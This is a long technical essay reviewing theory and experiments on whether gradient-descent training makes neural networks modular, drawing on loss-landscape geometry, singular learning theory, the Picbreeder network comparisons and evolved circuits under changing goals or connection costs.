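Informally counting the weight changes that leave a module's output unchanged does not show that modules have more freedom. If the rest of a network needs only two numbers from a module with a thousand weights, many changes to those weights leave both numbers unchanged. But a densely connected network of the same size can also change in many ways without changing its output. The count also requires the module's output to stay fixed, which is an extra constraint beyond keeping the whole network's output fixed.

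The determinant allows a more careful comparison. Suppose the weights form two modules, and the output's responses to weights in different modules are uncorrelated, so their products sum to zero over the data. H then has a block A for one module, a block B for the other, and zeros elsewhere. By Fischer's inequality, any matrix with diagonal blocks A and B and no negative eigenvalues has a determinant of at most det(A) × det(B), whatever the off-diagonal blocks contain. The determinant reaches this maximum when those blocks are zero, so for given A and B, separate modules have the largest determinant and the *smallest* volume.

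The table compares two uncoupled weights with two strongly coupled ones, with both diagonal entries of H equal to 1 in each case. The noise column gives the average loss after adding independent random noise of variance σ² to each weight.

| Off-diagonal entries | Eigenvalues | Determinant | Relative volume | Average loss under noise | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | σ² | 1.41 |
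| 0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.67 | σ² | 1.81 |

With coupling, lowering one weight can offset raising the other, so the low-loss region becomes a long, narrow valley with 1.67 times the volume of the uncoupled region. Random noise has the same average effect in both cases because that effect depends only on the diagonal of the Hessian. The Hessian's Frobenius norm is smaller without coupling, which helps stochastic gradient descent stay near a solution. An argument that modules are stable under sampling noise therefore doesn't support the claim that they fill more of weight space.

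If modular solutions have more volume, the advantage must come from fewer or smaller features within the blocks. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* describes how this could happen. When two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, changing any later weight affects the output in the same way for both. A network that discards information early therefore tends to have fewer independent features, and a narrow interface between modules discards information.

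Suppose a network has to compute whether two digits have the same parity. Two modules each process one digit and pass a single bit, odd or even, to a final part with 50 weights. That part receives only four different inputs, so at least 46 directions among its weights are flat. If the modules passed on the digits themselves, it would receive 100 different inputs, enough to fix all 50 weights. But if an early part mixed the digits and passed on only whether their parities match, the final part would receive two different inputs and have at least 48 flat directions. The flatness comes from discarding information, which a network can do whether or not it is modular.

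Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a similar result by counting a network's degeneracy, its freedom to change weights without changing what it computes. If the activations in a layer satisfy one linear relation on all the training data, one weight is freed for every unit in the next layer. Degeneracy also comes from synchronised units, which use the ReLU activation function (it replaces negative values with zero) and are active on exactly the same inputs. A block of k synchronised units contributes up to k² free directions, so six units that all behave differently contribute up to 6, two blocks of three up to 18, and a single block of six up to 36. Two synchronised modules can therefore have more freedom than six unrelated units but less than one undivided block, so the count is higher for networks that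 perform fewer distinct operations.

Bushnaq and colleagues also offer what they call a heuristic argument that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate, and they base a method for finding modules on it. The 2022 project's early tests on simple networks seemed to support the link between modularity and breadth, but its members asked for replications. The conjecture does not follow from separation alone, though it may hold for the modules that networks form in practice.

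### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed singular learning theory for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. The theory avoids the infinite volumes by measuring how fast the low-loss region shrinks as ε approaches zero. The ellipsoid's volume shrinks in proportion to ε^(n/2). Near other minima, the volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor, where λ is the local learning coefficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets a small λ as low effective complexity, since more nearby settings reach a similarly low loss.

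In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet gives the example of a model with ten weights whose loss is a sum of eight squares. Its λ is 8/2 = 4, compared with 5 if all ten weights mattered. Half the rank of the Hessian gives the same answer here, but not always. For a model with a single weight w and loss w⁴, the region where the loss is below ε has a half-width of ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼ even though the Hessian is zero at the minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that symmetries and redundant weights typically make the quadratic approximation fail in deep networks.

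The theory describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After N examples, a region with average loss L and coefficient λ holds a share of the updated probability (the posterior) roughly proportional to e^(−NL) × N^(−λ). If two solutions have equal loss and coefficients of 4 and 5, the simpler one, with λ = 4, is about 10,000 times more probable after 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. If the complex one's loss is lower by 0.001 per example, it overtakes the simpler one at about 9,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) accordingly describes λ as the quantity that determines which of the algorithms with equal loss the posterior favours.

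This preference is precise, but it need not be for modules. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) considers a linear network that maps d inputs through r hidden units to d outputs, for which λ = r(2d − r)/2. Here r is the rank of the map, the number of independent directions that pass through it. With two inputs, the map that copies each input to its own output has rank 2 and λ = 2. The map that sends the sum of the inputs to both outputs is tangled, but it has rank 1 and a lower coefficient, λ = 1.5.

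Those two maps are different functions, so they would not both be solutions to the same task. But a modular map and a tangled one can also have the same rank, and then λ does not distinguish them. With d = 100 and r = 10, λ is 950 whether ten inputs each feed one output or rotations spread the same map over all 100 inputs and outputs. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) makes the general point that the theory's measurements cannot by themselves identify the computation behind a change in geometry.

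The theory also assumes a learner that weighs all regions at once, whereas gradient descent starts at one point and follows the slope. Murfet told AXRP that there is no rigorous justification yet for extending the theory from Bayesian learning to stochastic gradient descent. His group looked for the kind of stages the theory predicts and found four or five in the training of transformers with about three million weights (transformers are the type of network behind most language models). This makes the analogy between the two kinds of learning more plausible, but it doesn't show that volume decides which solution training reaches.

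### Does training find the largest regions?

Large trained networks seem to sit in broad minima. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* found that larger language models tolerate random changes to their weights better. Each model has a region around its weights where performance hardly changes, and its abilities collapse outside that region. The loss still rose sharply in the worst directions. These results show where training ends, but not whether it ended there *because* the region was large.

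A more direct test compares the solutions that training could have reached with the ones it did reach. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* reports such a test in networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, where the number of flat directions did little to predict which solutions training reached. In further tests on very small datasets, networks with more spare weights were less likely to reach solutions with extra flat directions. The paper suggests that less flat solutions may have become easier to find. Networks this small may not be representative, but they make the claim easiest to check.

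*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post from a 2023 research programme, proposes a different rule, in which stochastic gradient descent repeatedly makes whichever improvement is easiest to reach from its current position and then builds on it. Suppose one solution consists of two circuits (small working parts of a network), each of which needs ten correct weights and lowers the loss by itself, while another needs 20 correct weights before the loss falls at all. If each weight had ten possible values and the search were random, finding the two circuits would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ guesses and finding the other solution about 10²⁰. Gradient descent follows a slope instead of guessing, but the two-circuit solution still has the advantage because it provides a slope from the start.

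If this is right, a network that can solve a task in two ways should tend to learn both, even though learning only one would be simpler. The researchers tested this with images that combined a handwritten digit and a pattern. The two always had the same label, so the network could classify an image using either one. The network learned separate modules for the digits and the patterns at comparable rates. When the researchers moved the weights in a direction that disabled pattern reading, digit reading was almost unaffected. The loss of the whole network rose noticeably, though only to about a tenth of the disabled circuit's loss.

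The researchers explain this by saying that the circuits fail on different images. Suppose each circuit is certain about 90 per cent of the images and guesses among ten labels on the rest. Its average loss is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If the images that are difficult for one circuit are unrelated to those that are difficult for the other, both fail on only 1 per cent, and the combined loss is about 0.023. After one circuit has formed, the loss therefore still slopes down towards the second. If the loss were flat at that point, training would have stopped after the first circuit.

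A second experiment, on modular addition, fit the proposal less well. Networks solve this task using several circuits that each supply part of the answer. The circuits formed in sequence, but two or three often appeared together, which would be unlikely if each formed independently.

The post predicts that networks will favour modularity and parallel computation over depth. The experiment with digits and patterns gives this some support, but the researchers had built two independent routes to the answer into the images. Real tasks often need steps that depend on one another, and the post says that later circuits can use the outputs of earlier ones, so greedy learning could produce a long chain of dependencies. The experiment also counts against using local flatness to find modules, because close to the minimum, the directions that belonged to single circuits had high curvature and did not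 line up with the Hessian's eigenvectors.

### Simplicity before training

Even if volume matters, the resulting bias may not be specific to gradient descent. The architecture fixes the volume of weight space that computes a given function, and it does so before training begins, so any method that tends to land in large regions would have the same bias.

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied this in untrained networks. They gave networks random weights, computed the outputs on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, with measures that included the share of high frequencies and how far a standard algorithm could compress the outputs. Nearly all networks with ReLU units computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections,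 which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying activations together raised it. Random-weight transformers also produced simple sequences. The team also built an architecture with no preference for low frequencies, so not all networks have this bias.

This weakens the case that simplicity comes from gradient descent. Training still matters, though, because gradient descent can find complex functions that random sampling almost never would, as Teney and colleagues note.

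The more serious limit for the question of modules is that these measures describe a network's function, not how the network computes it. The separate, rotated and mixed networks for x₁² + x₂² compute the same function, so they have the same complexity on all of these measures, yet only two of them have separable hidden parts. A later section covers the hypothesis that networks learn something like short programs, which is a stronger claim about the computation itself.

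### Collapse towards smaller networks

One simplifying effect does come from the training method. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) identifies sets of weights that stochastic gradient descent can't leave once it enters them. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, and the activation function gives zero for an input of zero, the gradients for those weights are also zero, so the weights stay at zero. If two units in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer.

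Noise from random batches can pull the weights towards these sets. When a unit is nearly switched off, updates are roughly proportional to its remaining weights, so each step multiplies those weights by some factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the weights by 0.9, so over many steps they almost certainly shrink towards zero, even though the average factor is 1.05.

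For a single weight, Chen and colleagues derive an exact condition: the set at zero attracts training if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

Here L″ is the curvature of the loss, and D measures the gradient noise, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. If the noise is strong enough, the condition can hold even where L″ is negative. Training then removes a unit even though keeping it would lower the loss. The team found both vanished and duplicate units in trained deep networks. The noise behind this effect comes from ordinary batch sampling. The section on training conditions covers the noise that some researchers deliberately inject into activations.

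Reducing the number of units in a network does not necessarily make them more separable. Suppose a network has four hidden units, two computing (x₁ + x₂)² and two computing (x₁ − x₂)², and outputs a quarter of their sum, which is x₁² + x₂². Merging the duplicates gives the two-unit mixed network described earlier, which has no separable hidden parts.

The condition suggests that collapse could be more likely to remove specialised units than general ones. A unit that helps on only a few examples receives a large gradient from some batches and none from others, whereas a unit that helps equally on every example receives almost the same gradient from every batch. For the same average gradient, the specialised unit therefore has more noise, which makes collapse more likely. This is an inference from the condition, not an experimental result, but if it holds in large networks, units that serve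 rare inputs would be among the first to disappear.

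## The case against: why gradient descent may mix parts that could stay separate

Suppose a network already has two separate modules, so the weights connecting them are zero. Gradient descent updates these weights by the same rule as any others. If a connection between the modules would lower the loss, even slightly or only for a while, the next step creates it. This applies to every possible connection at every step, and it is the strongest reason to expect gradient descent to mix parts that could stay separate.

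### How a missing connection grows

Let unit j belong to one module and unit i to another. Unit j has activation a_j, and z_i is the weighted sum that unit i receives. A connection of weight w_ij adds w_ij·a_j to that sum, so the loss on an example changes with w_ij at the rate (∂L/∂z_i)·a_j. Write e_i for −∂L/∂z_i, the error signal at unit i, which is positive when a larger sum would lower the loss. A step of gradient descent then changes the connection by

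Δw_ij = η⟨e_i a_j⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over the training examples.

The weight becomes positive if unit j tends to be active when unit i's sum is too low, and negative if j tends to be active when the sum is too high. This depends only on whether j's activity correlates with the error that i's module has not yet corrected, so it can happen even if j's module has nothing to do with i's task.

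For example, suppose a module has to output x₁, while another module carries x₂. Both are +1 or −1 equally often, and their correlation is ρ. The output is wx₁ + cx₂, where c is the cross-connection, and the loss is half the squared error. The average product of the error and x₂ is ρ(1 − w) − c. If both weights start at 0, this equals ρ, so the cross-connection grows from the first step. As w approaches 1, the first term fades and the second pushes c back towards 0. For very small steps,

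c(t) = ½(e^(−(1−ρ)t) − e^(−(1+ρ)t))

where t is the number of steps times η.

| Correlation ρ | Largest c during training | Final c without weight decay | Final c with weight decay of λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

Without weight decay, the mixing is temporary as long as the two inputs sometimes disagree, but it can last a long time. When their correlation is 0.99, the inputs differ on one example in 200, and the network learns what they have in common about 200 times faster than it learns to tell them apart. If training stops early, the cross-connection remains.

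### When the pressure stops

The connection stops growing once the network fits every example, because every error e_i is then zero. It can also stop growing while some error remains, if that error no longer correlates with the activity the connection would carry.

Weight decay then shrinks connections that don't help. Between correlated modules, though, a cross-connection helps by lowering the penalty, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. This is why some mixing remains in the last column of the table. The effect is large there because λ = 0.1 is strong for this example. With λ = 0.001 and a correlation of 0.8, the final c is only 0.002. Weight decay therefore removes the mixing caused by weak correlations but tends to preserve the mixing caused by very strong ones.

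The example also favours modularity because, unless ρ = 1, the only solution with zero error has no cross-connection. Hidden layers remove this advantage. The rotated network for x₁² + x₂² has zero loss with all its cross-connections in place, so gradient descent has no error to reduce by removing them. Practical networks also start with random weights on every connection. To become modular, they have to lose existing connections, but gradient descent can often leave a connection alone and adjust later weights to compensate.

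### Redundant inputs

The case in the last row of the table favours mixing most. If x₂ always equals x₁, the example is the same as the two-weight network in the first section. Any blend of the two inputs works, and gradient descent starting from zero uses both equally.

The split depends on the relative strength of the signals. If x₂ is always m times x₁, the gradient for c is m times the gradient for w throughout training, and at the end the cross-connection supplies m²/(1 + m²) of the output. A copy twice as strong as the original supplies 80 per cent, so if x₂ later disappears, the output falls to 20 per cent of its correct value. The training loss can't show this dependence on x₂ because the ratio between the two signals never changes in the training data.

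When the same information reaches a network by several routes, gradient descent tends to use all of them, even if one would be enough. This is a strong argument because such redundancy is common in real data. In photographs, for example, an object's colour often correlates with its shape and background.

### Exact results for linear networks

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, worked out a version of this argument for a family of datasets. They imagined an agent that receives an object's position and description (large or small, square or circular, red or blue). The agent must output a series of left and right turns, as well as a code for the whole route that is different for every object.

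Each dataset has n features with values of +1 or −1 and contains every combination of them once, which makes 2ⁿ examples. The turns are outputs that copy some of these features. Jarvis and colleagues call these inputs and outputs compositional, because the same few features recur in different combinations. The other inputs identify individual examples. Each block of them has one input per example, which equals r for that example and 0 for all others. The route codes are outputs with the same form.

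A network can compute the turns from the features alone, or use the name tags to look up the answer for each example. The first method generalises much better. With three features there are eight examples, and any three linearly independent ones fix the mapping from features to turns. Three random examples are enough 57 per cent of the time, and four are enough 91 per cent of the time. A lookup table has to be trained on all eight examples. Jarvis and colleagues call a network's mapping systematic if it keeps the compositional part separate, so that name tags don't affect the turns and features don't affect the route codes.

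They then studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function, which compute ŷ = W₂W₁x. Such a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, but its training isn't simple, because the two weight matrices multiply each other. If training starts from small weights, the overall mapping splits into independent patterns of association between inputs and outputs, called modes. The strength π of each mode follows

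π(t) = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(dπ₀)) e^(−2st/τ))

where s measures how strongly the mode's inputs and outputs correlate in the data, d measures how much the inputs vary along the mode, π₀ is the starting strength, and τ sets the time scale. This is an S-shaped curve that ends at s/d. Modes with stronger correlations rise earlier. Simulated networks followed the predicted curves closely.

Of the three kinds of mode in the datasets, the one that produces the turns takes input from both the features and the name tags, and also contributes to the route codes. As this mode grows, all these links grow with it. So a densely connected network does not learn the systematic mapping for any dataset in the family, although its weights could represent it.

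Using separate hidden units for turns and route codes did not solve the problem, because the units for turns still received the name tags. The mapping became systematic only when Jarvis and colleagues completely separated both the inputs and the outputs. If they let any name tags or route codes into the compositional module, it behaved like the dense network again.

### How much mixing the theory predicts

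"Systematic" is an all-or-nothing property here, so the result does not by itself show that the mixing is large. With k blocks of name tags, the rule for copies gives the share of each turn that comes from the tags:

kr²/(2ⁿ + kr²)

For three features, three blocks and r = 1, the share is 3/11, or 27 per cent. For ten features, it is 3/1,027, or about 0.3 per cent. Each feature is active in every example but a name tag is active in only one, so the features receive far more training as the dataset grows. A network with ten features fails the strict definition, but most people would call it very nearly modular.

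With few examples, the mixing does affect generalisation. Suppose the three-feature network trains on only the four examples whose features multiply to +1. A new combination's name tags were never active in training, so their weights are still close to their starting values and only the features contribute to the output. That output has the right sign but only 4/7 of the right size, whereas a fully partitioned network gets it exactly right.

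Jarvis and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks on images of three handwritten digits side by side. The networks had to name each digit separately and also pick the full three-digit number out of 1,000 options. In a dense convolutional network, the error on separate digits could not settle until the error on full numbers was fairly low. A split network, with half of the convolutional filters for each task, did not have this problem. Of all the outputs in both networks, only the split network's digit outputs generalised well.

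The digit experiment supports the general idea that unrelated demands on shared units can do harm, but it doesn't test the redundancy argument, because the images contained no name tags. In a linear network with enough hidden units, route codes change how quickly the network learns the turns, but not the final mapping from inputs to turns. The damage in the digit experiment must therefore involve something the linear analysis leaves out, such as how nonlinear units share features.

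The exact results are also limited because they assume small initial weights, small steps, full batches and squared error. Jarvis and colleagues chose the correct partition themselves, so the results do not show how a network could find it.

Ren and Sutherland's *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics* seems to support the opposite view. They show that, among one-to-one mappings, compositional ones have the shortest description, and they argue that a bias towards simplicity is usually intrinsic to training by gradient descent. This would partly explain why some models generalise compositionally without special encouragement.

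The two claims can both hold because they involve different notions of simplicity. "Copy x₁" is a shorter description than "take half of x₁ and half of x₂", but the second solution has smaller weights. Gradient descent from small weights reaches the second solution when the inputs are redundant; otherwise, the two notions may agree. Ren and Sutherland's claim is also about mappings from inputs to outputs, and a network can compute a compositional mapping even if it mixes its parts internally.

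### Two ways to draw a skull

So far the argument has relied on small calculations where a modular solution exists but gradient descent misses it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found an example in networks that draw pictures.

The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image is the output of a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns its colour. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then randomly changed the parents' networks, including by adding units and connections. Over many generations, simple patterns turned into a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

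These networks are unusually easy to inspect because a single image shows a network's output for every possible input, and each hidden unit's activity can be shown as an image too.

Kumar and colleagues converted the irregular evolved networks into ordinary layered ones that perform the same computation. They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights to reproduce the image, using all 65,536 pixels at every step for 100,000 steps. The trained networks produced nearly identical pictures. The evolved weights fit in the same architecture, so a well-organised solution existed.

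The networks look very different inside. The evolved skull network has left-right symmetry from the early layers through to the output, and separate units for the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches and fine ripples, and the two sides become symmetric only in the final image.

The team also varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorts the whole picture. Some weights in the trained apple control its size but also alter the stem.

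Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's arrangement a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept in several disconnected places, such as by drawing the left and right wings of a butterfly separately. "Entangled" means that features that should be independent affect one another, such as the colour of the apple's stem and the colour of the background. Kumar and colleagues call the opposite a unified factored representation, and these two terms closely match, respectively, the reuse and the separation of functions that Csordás and colleagues looked for.

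Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations in neural networks generally, including language models. The evidence for language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has separate mechanisms for the same task. However, a single adding mechanism would make the same mistakes if it received less reliable input about animals. GPT-4 also does not make these mistakes.

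### Could the order be hidden by a rotation?

Saha and colleagues found that separable parts can be invisible in single units. One could therefore object that the trained skull network may be as well organised as the evolved one, but along directions that mix many units.

Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they used principal component analysis, which re-expresses a layer's activity along the directions in which it varies most. This made the trained skull look slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved one. Second, they varied the weights along random directions instead of one at a time. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still fell apart. Networks that used only ReLU units were also disordered.

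These checks make a hidden order less likely but don't rule it out. The directions of greatest variation may not separate the mouth from the eyes, and a random direction would almost certainly miss the directions that do. Searching for separating directions, as Saha and colleagues did, would be a stronger test. The comparisons also rely on judging pictures by eye, although Kumar and colleagues published every weight sweep so that others could check their selection.

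### What else differed between the networks

The comparison does not isolate the effect of gradient descent, because the two kinds of network had very different histories. Kumar and colleagues discuss most of these differences.

One difference is that Picbreeder's visitors kept images they found interesting. A network has more interesting offspring if small changes to it produce a new expression rather than noise, so this selects directly for weights with meaningful effects. The trained networks were not selected this way. The three pictures are also among Picbreeder's best-known discoveries, while most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs.

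Nothing in the task replaced that pressure. A network that draws one skull never has to open the mouth, so separate control of the mouth doesn't lower its loss. It is also trained on every pixel on both sides of the face, so reusing what it learned about one side for the other doesn't help. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a single network on many skulls, which might produce a unified solution or might just produce more fragments.

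Evolution also built its networks gradually from small ones, and it found symmetry long before it found a skull, so later networks inherited the symmetry. The formula for a missing connection suggests why this order could matter. If the target and every hidden unit's response are exactly symmetric, the error signals are symmetric too. Suppose a unit's error signal is 0.3 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. These two pixels then contribute 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0 to the gradient for a connection that would bring in x. All other pairs of pixels cancel in the same way, so the connection stays at zero. With random starting weights, the error signals are lopsided and the pairs don't cancel. Full-batch gradient descent can therefore preserve a symmetry that it would not have found. This calculation ignores the skull's slight asymmetry, and small deviations could still grow.

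The most important confound is the fixed target. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, NEAT evolved networks to match existing Picbreeder images without any human choices. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. So evolution also seems to produce untidy networks when the target is a fixed picture, and a later section describes evolved circuits that lose their modularity under a fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues therefore do not blame gradient descent alone.

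The training was also unusual because each step used the whole image, so there was no sampling noise to drive the simplification described in the previous section. The paper's description of the training doesn't mention weight decay either. We can therefore learn little from the results about how sampling noise or weight decay would affect the skull.

### Follow-up experiments

Later work on the same images has begun to separate these factors, starting with the wiring. Kumar and colleagues had tried training the evolved skull network's original sparse wiring with gradient descent, but all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the image. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring in the layered version and gave the other weights new random values. They then trained the network with Adam, the optimiser on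 which AdamW is based, and many hidden units became symmetric. The result was fragile and never matched the original, but it shows that gradient descent produces more orderly units when most of the cross-connections are missing.

Do and colleagues also started from dense networks, repeatedly removed one unit from any pair with very similar responses, and retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric units. Three standard pruning methods did not produce such units at the same network size, so it matters which connections remain as well as how many. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the results got worse with more or fewer.

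Their numerical score needs some caution because it measures robustness more directly than separate control. They changed each remaining weight slightly and used an AI model that can interpret images to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that passed, and a weight also passes if changing it does nothing visible. The standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures, while removing similar units always scored above 0.

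Networks trained with Muon, a relative of Shampoo, reached a lower loss and scored higher than those trained with Adam. If the score tracks modularity, this counts against the earlier prediction that Shampoo-like methods would produce less modular networks than simpler optimisers.

Do and colleagues also offer a proof that compositional solutions become a vanishing share of all good solutions as networks get wider, but the proof has problems. Their definition of a compositional solution requires many weights to be exactly zero, so such solutions have no volume in weight space at any width. For networks of depth two, their upper bound on the share also approaches 1 as the width grows, so it excludes nothing. The intuition behind the proof is still reasonable, since a wider network has more cross-connections that would all have to stay close to zero.

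Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead of the wiring. They repeated the butterfly comparison and again found disorderly units after ordinary training. They then added an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity. They trained the first network to draw the butterfly while keeping its activity easy to compress. It produced a nearly identical butterfly with much more regular hidden units. Regular units therefore do not require human selection or gradual growth, at least on this task.

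The method also helped on a task where regularity has a measurable benefit. Small transformers that learn division modulo 97 show *grokking*, which means they fit the training examples early but solve new ones only much later. With the added network, the median transformer reached 99 per cent accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth of the steps needed with weight decay alone. This links compressible activity to faster generalisation, but Sheppard and colleagues did not show that the transformers had separable parts. Kumar and colleagues had warned that compression differs from good organisation. For example, the most compact description of a single skull does not need a separate control for opening its mouth.

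Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide a comparison that doesn't depend on Picbreeder's history. They built ReLU networks by hand to compute y = |x| so that a single weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. Most ReLU networks that learn this function from random weights have no such weight. They fit the training interval but don't continue the pattern outside it, and changes to their weights rarely produce another symmetric function.

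Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks with a loss that rewarded matching the internal representations of well-organised networks, and the new networks forgot less during later training. Gradient descent can therefore move a network towards a better-organised solution when the loss specifies one. However, this method requires an organised network to copy, and the ordinary loss is the same for any network that produces the same image.

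## The view that modularity depends on training conditions

Lehman and Stanley obtained better-organised networks by changing the loss, but they needed an organised network to copy. Other changes to training encourage modules without a network to copy. The effects of these changes support the view that gradient descent itself has little influence on whether a network becomes modular, and that modules form when the goals, penalties, noise or data in training give separate parts an advantage.

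### Changing goals

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used a genetic algorithm to evolve small logic circuits under fixed and changing goals. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo et al., 2009) summarises the results. One goal was to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. When this goal never changed, evolution typically produced compact circuits without separable parts, such as one with 10 gates. When the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and a version with OR in place of AND, the circuits were typically modular. One had 11 gates, with a module for each XOR and a final module for AND or OR. Only the final module had to change when the goal switched.

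When the goal is fixed, simulated evolution quickly moves to non-modular solutions, even if it starts from a modular one. Kashtan and colleagues explain that so many changes could connect the modules that at least one such change almost always improves performance. This is the evolutionary version of the argument about missing connections in the previous section.

Switching goals also made evolution faster, and the advantage grew with the difficulty of the goal. The speed-up scaled roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that took ten times as long had about five times the speed-up. But the goals had to be different combinations of the same subproblems. Switching between random goals usually produced neither modules nor faster evolution.

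The post *Evolution of Modularity* gives biological examples that fit this pattern. Different bacteria have to follow or avoid different chemicals, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and motion. The ribosome, which builds proteins, has requirements that hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. The post describes this as qualitative evidence.

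The 2022 AI Safety Camp project tried to repeat a second experiment by Kashtan and Alon, in which tiny neural networks looked for patterns on the left and right sides of a grid of eight pixels. The goal alternated between detecting patterns on both sides and detecting a pattern on either side. Kashtan and Alon had reported a separate module for each side, but the project's networks were densely connected under both fixed and changing goals. Varying the mutation rate, population size and selection strategy did not change this. The replication was not exact, because the project used a simpler selection method than the original and left out the logic circuits. But if the effect depends on such details, changing goals are a weaker explanation of modularity than they first seemed.

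The project's members suggested that repeatedly switching between the same two goals may favour a tangled network in which a few changes happen to turn "both" into "either". Drawing each new goal from a large set with shared subproblems would prevent this, because no single switch would recur often enough. They also considered a simpler explanation, that their algorithm couldn't find the modular solutions.

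### Changing goals under gradient descent

The 2009 model is easier to relate to gradient descent. It is a matrix of weights that turns inputs into outputs, and each weight changes in proportion to the slope of fitness with respect to that weight. Fitness falls as the squared error and the squares of the weights grow, so these updates are equivalent to gradient descent with weight decay.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs. The first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), which requires the two weights into each output to sum to 1. The penalty on weights favours ½ and ½, as in the two-weight network in the first section, so both outputs depend on both inputs. The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). If this were the only goal, the penalty would favour the weights ½ and −½ for the first output. Only the weights 1 and 0 achieve both goals, and with these weights the first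 output depends only on the first input. If the goals keep switching, the weights approach this solution.

When the goals switch very quickly, the weights follow the average of the two goals, which is the same as putting both examples in every training batch. The second example rules out the blended solution that the first allows, so the goals don't have to change over time. In ordinary training, varied data could also rule out blended solutions.

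The model also shows why a fixed goal might reduce modularity less under gradient descent than it did in the evolved circuits. Suppose the second goal disappears. The modular weights still achieve the first goal, so only the penalty on weights moves them, and without it they would not drift. With a penalty of strength ε = 0.001, they drift halfway back to the blend in about 350 units of time, whereas halving an error in the output takes about 0.17 units.

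But this model has no hidden layer, so the mapping from inputs to outputs is its entire structure. A network with a hidden layer could compute the same mapping by rotating the inputs and then reversing the rotation. So varied goals can force each output to depend on the right inputs without making the hidden units separable.

### Connection costs

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, used almost the same pixel task but kept the goal fixed. They evolved some networks for performance alone and others for both performance and low connection costs. Only the networks evolved with connection costs developed separate modules for the left and right pixels. When they then changed the goal once, from "both" to "either", the modular networks adapted faster. This suggests that modules can make networks more adaptable even if they evolved for another reason.

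A cost on connections can do something that weight decay can't. Weight decay doesn't pull at all on a weight of zero, so any useful correlation can start a new connection. A penalty of λ|w|, called an L1 penalty, pulls with the same strength however small the weight is. In the notation of the previous section, a missing connection from unit j to unit i can then grow only if

|⟨e_i a_j⟩| > λ

In that section's example of a module that outputs x₁ and also receives a correlated signal x₂, weight decay of λ = 0.1 left a cross-connection in place. An L1 penalty of the same strength removes it for any correlation below 1 and leaves the direct weight at 0.9. But if x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, every split of 0.9 between two positive weights gives the same total loss. A penalty that increases with connection length would favour the shorter connection.

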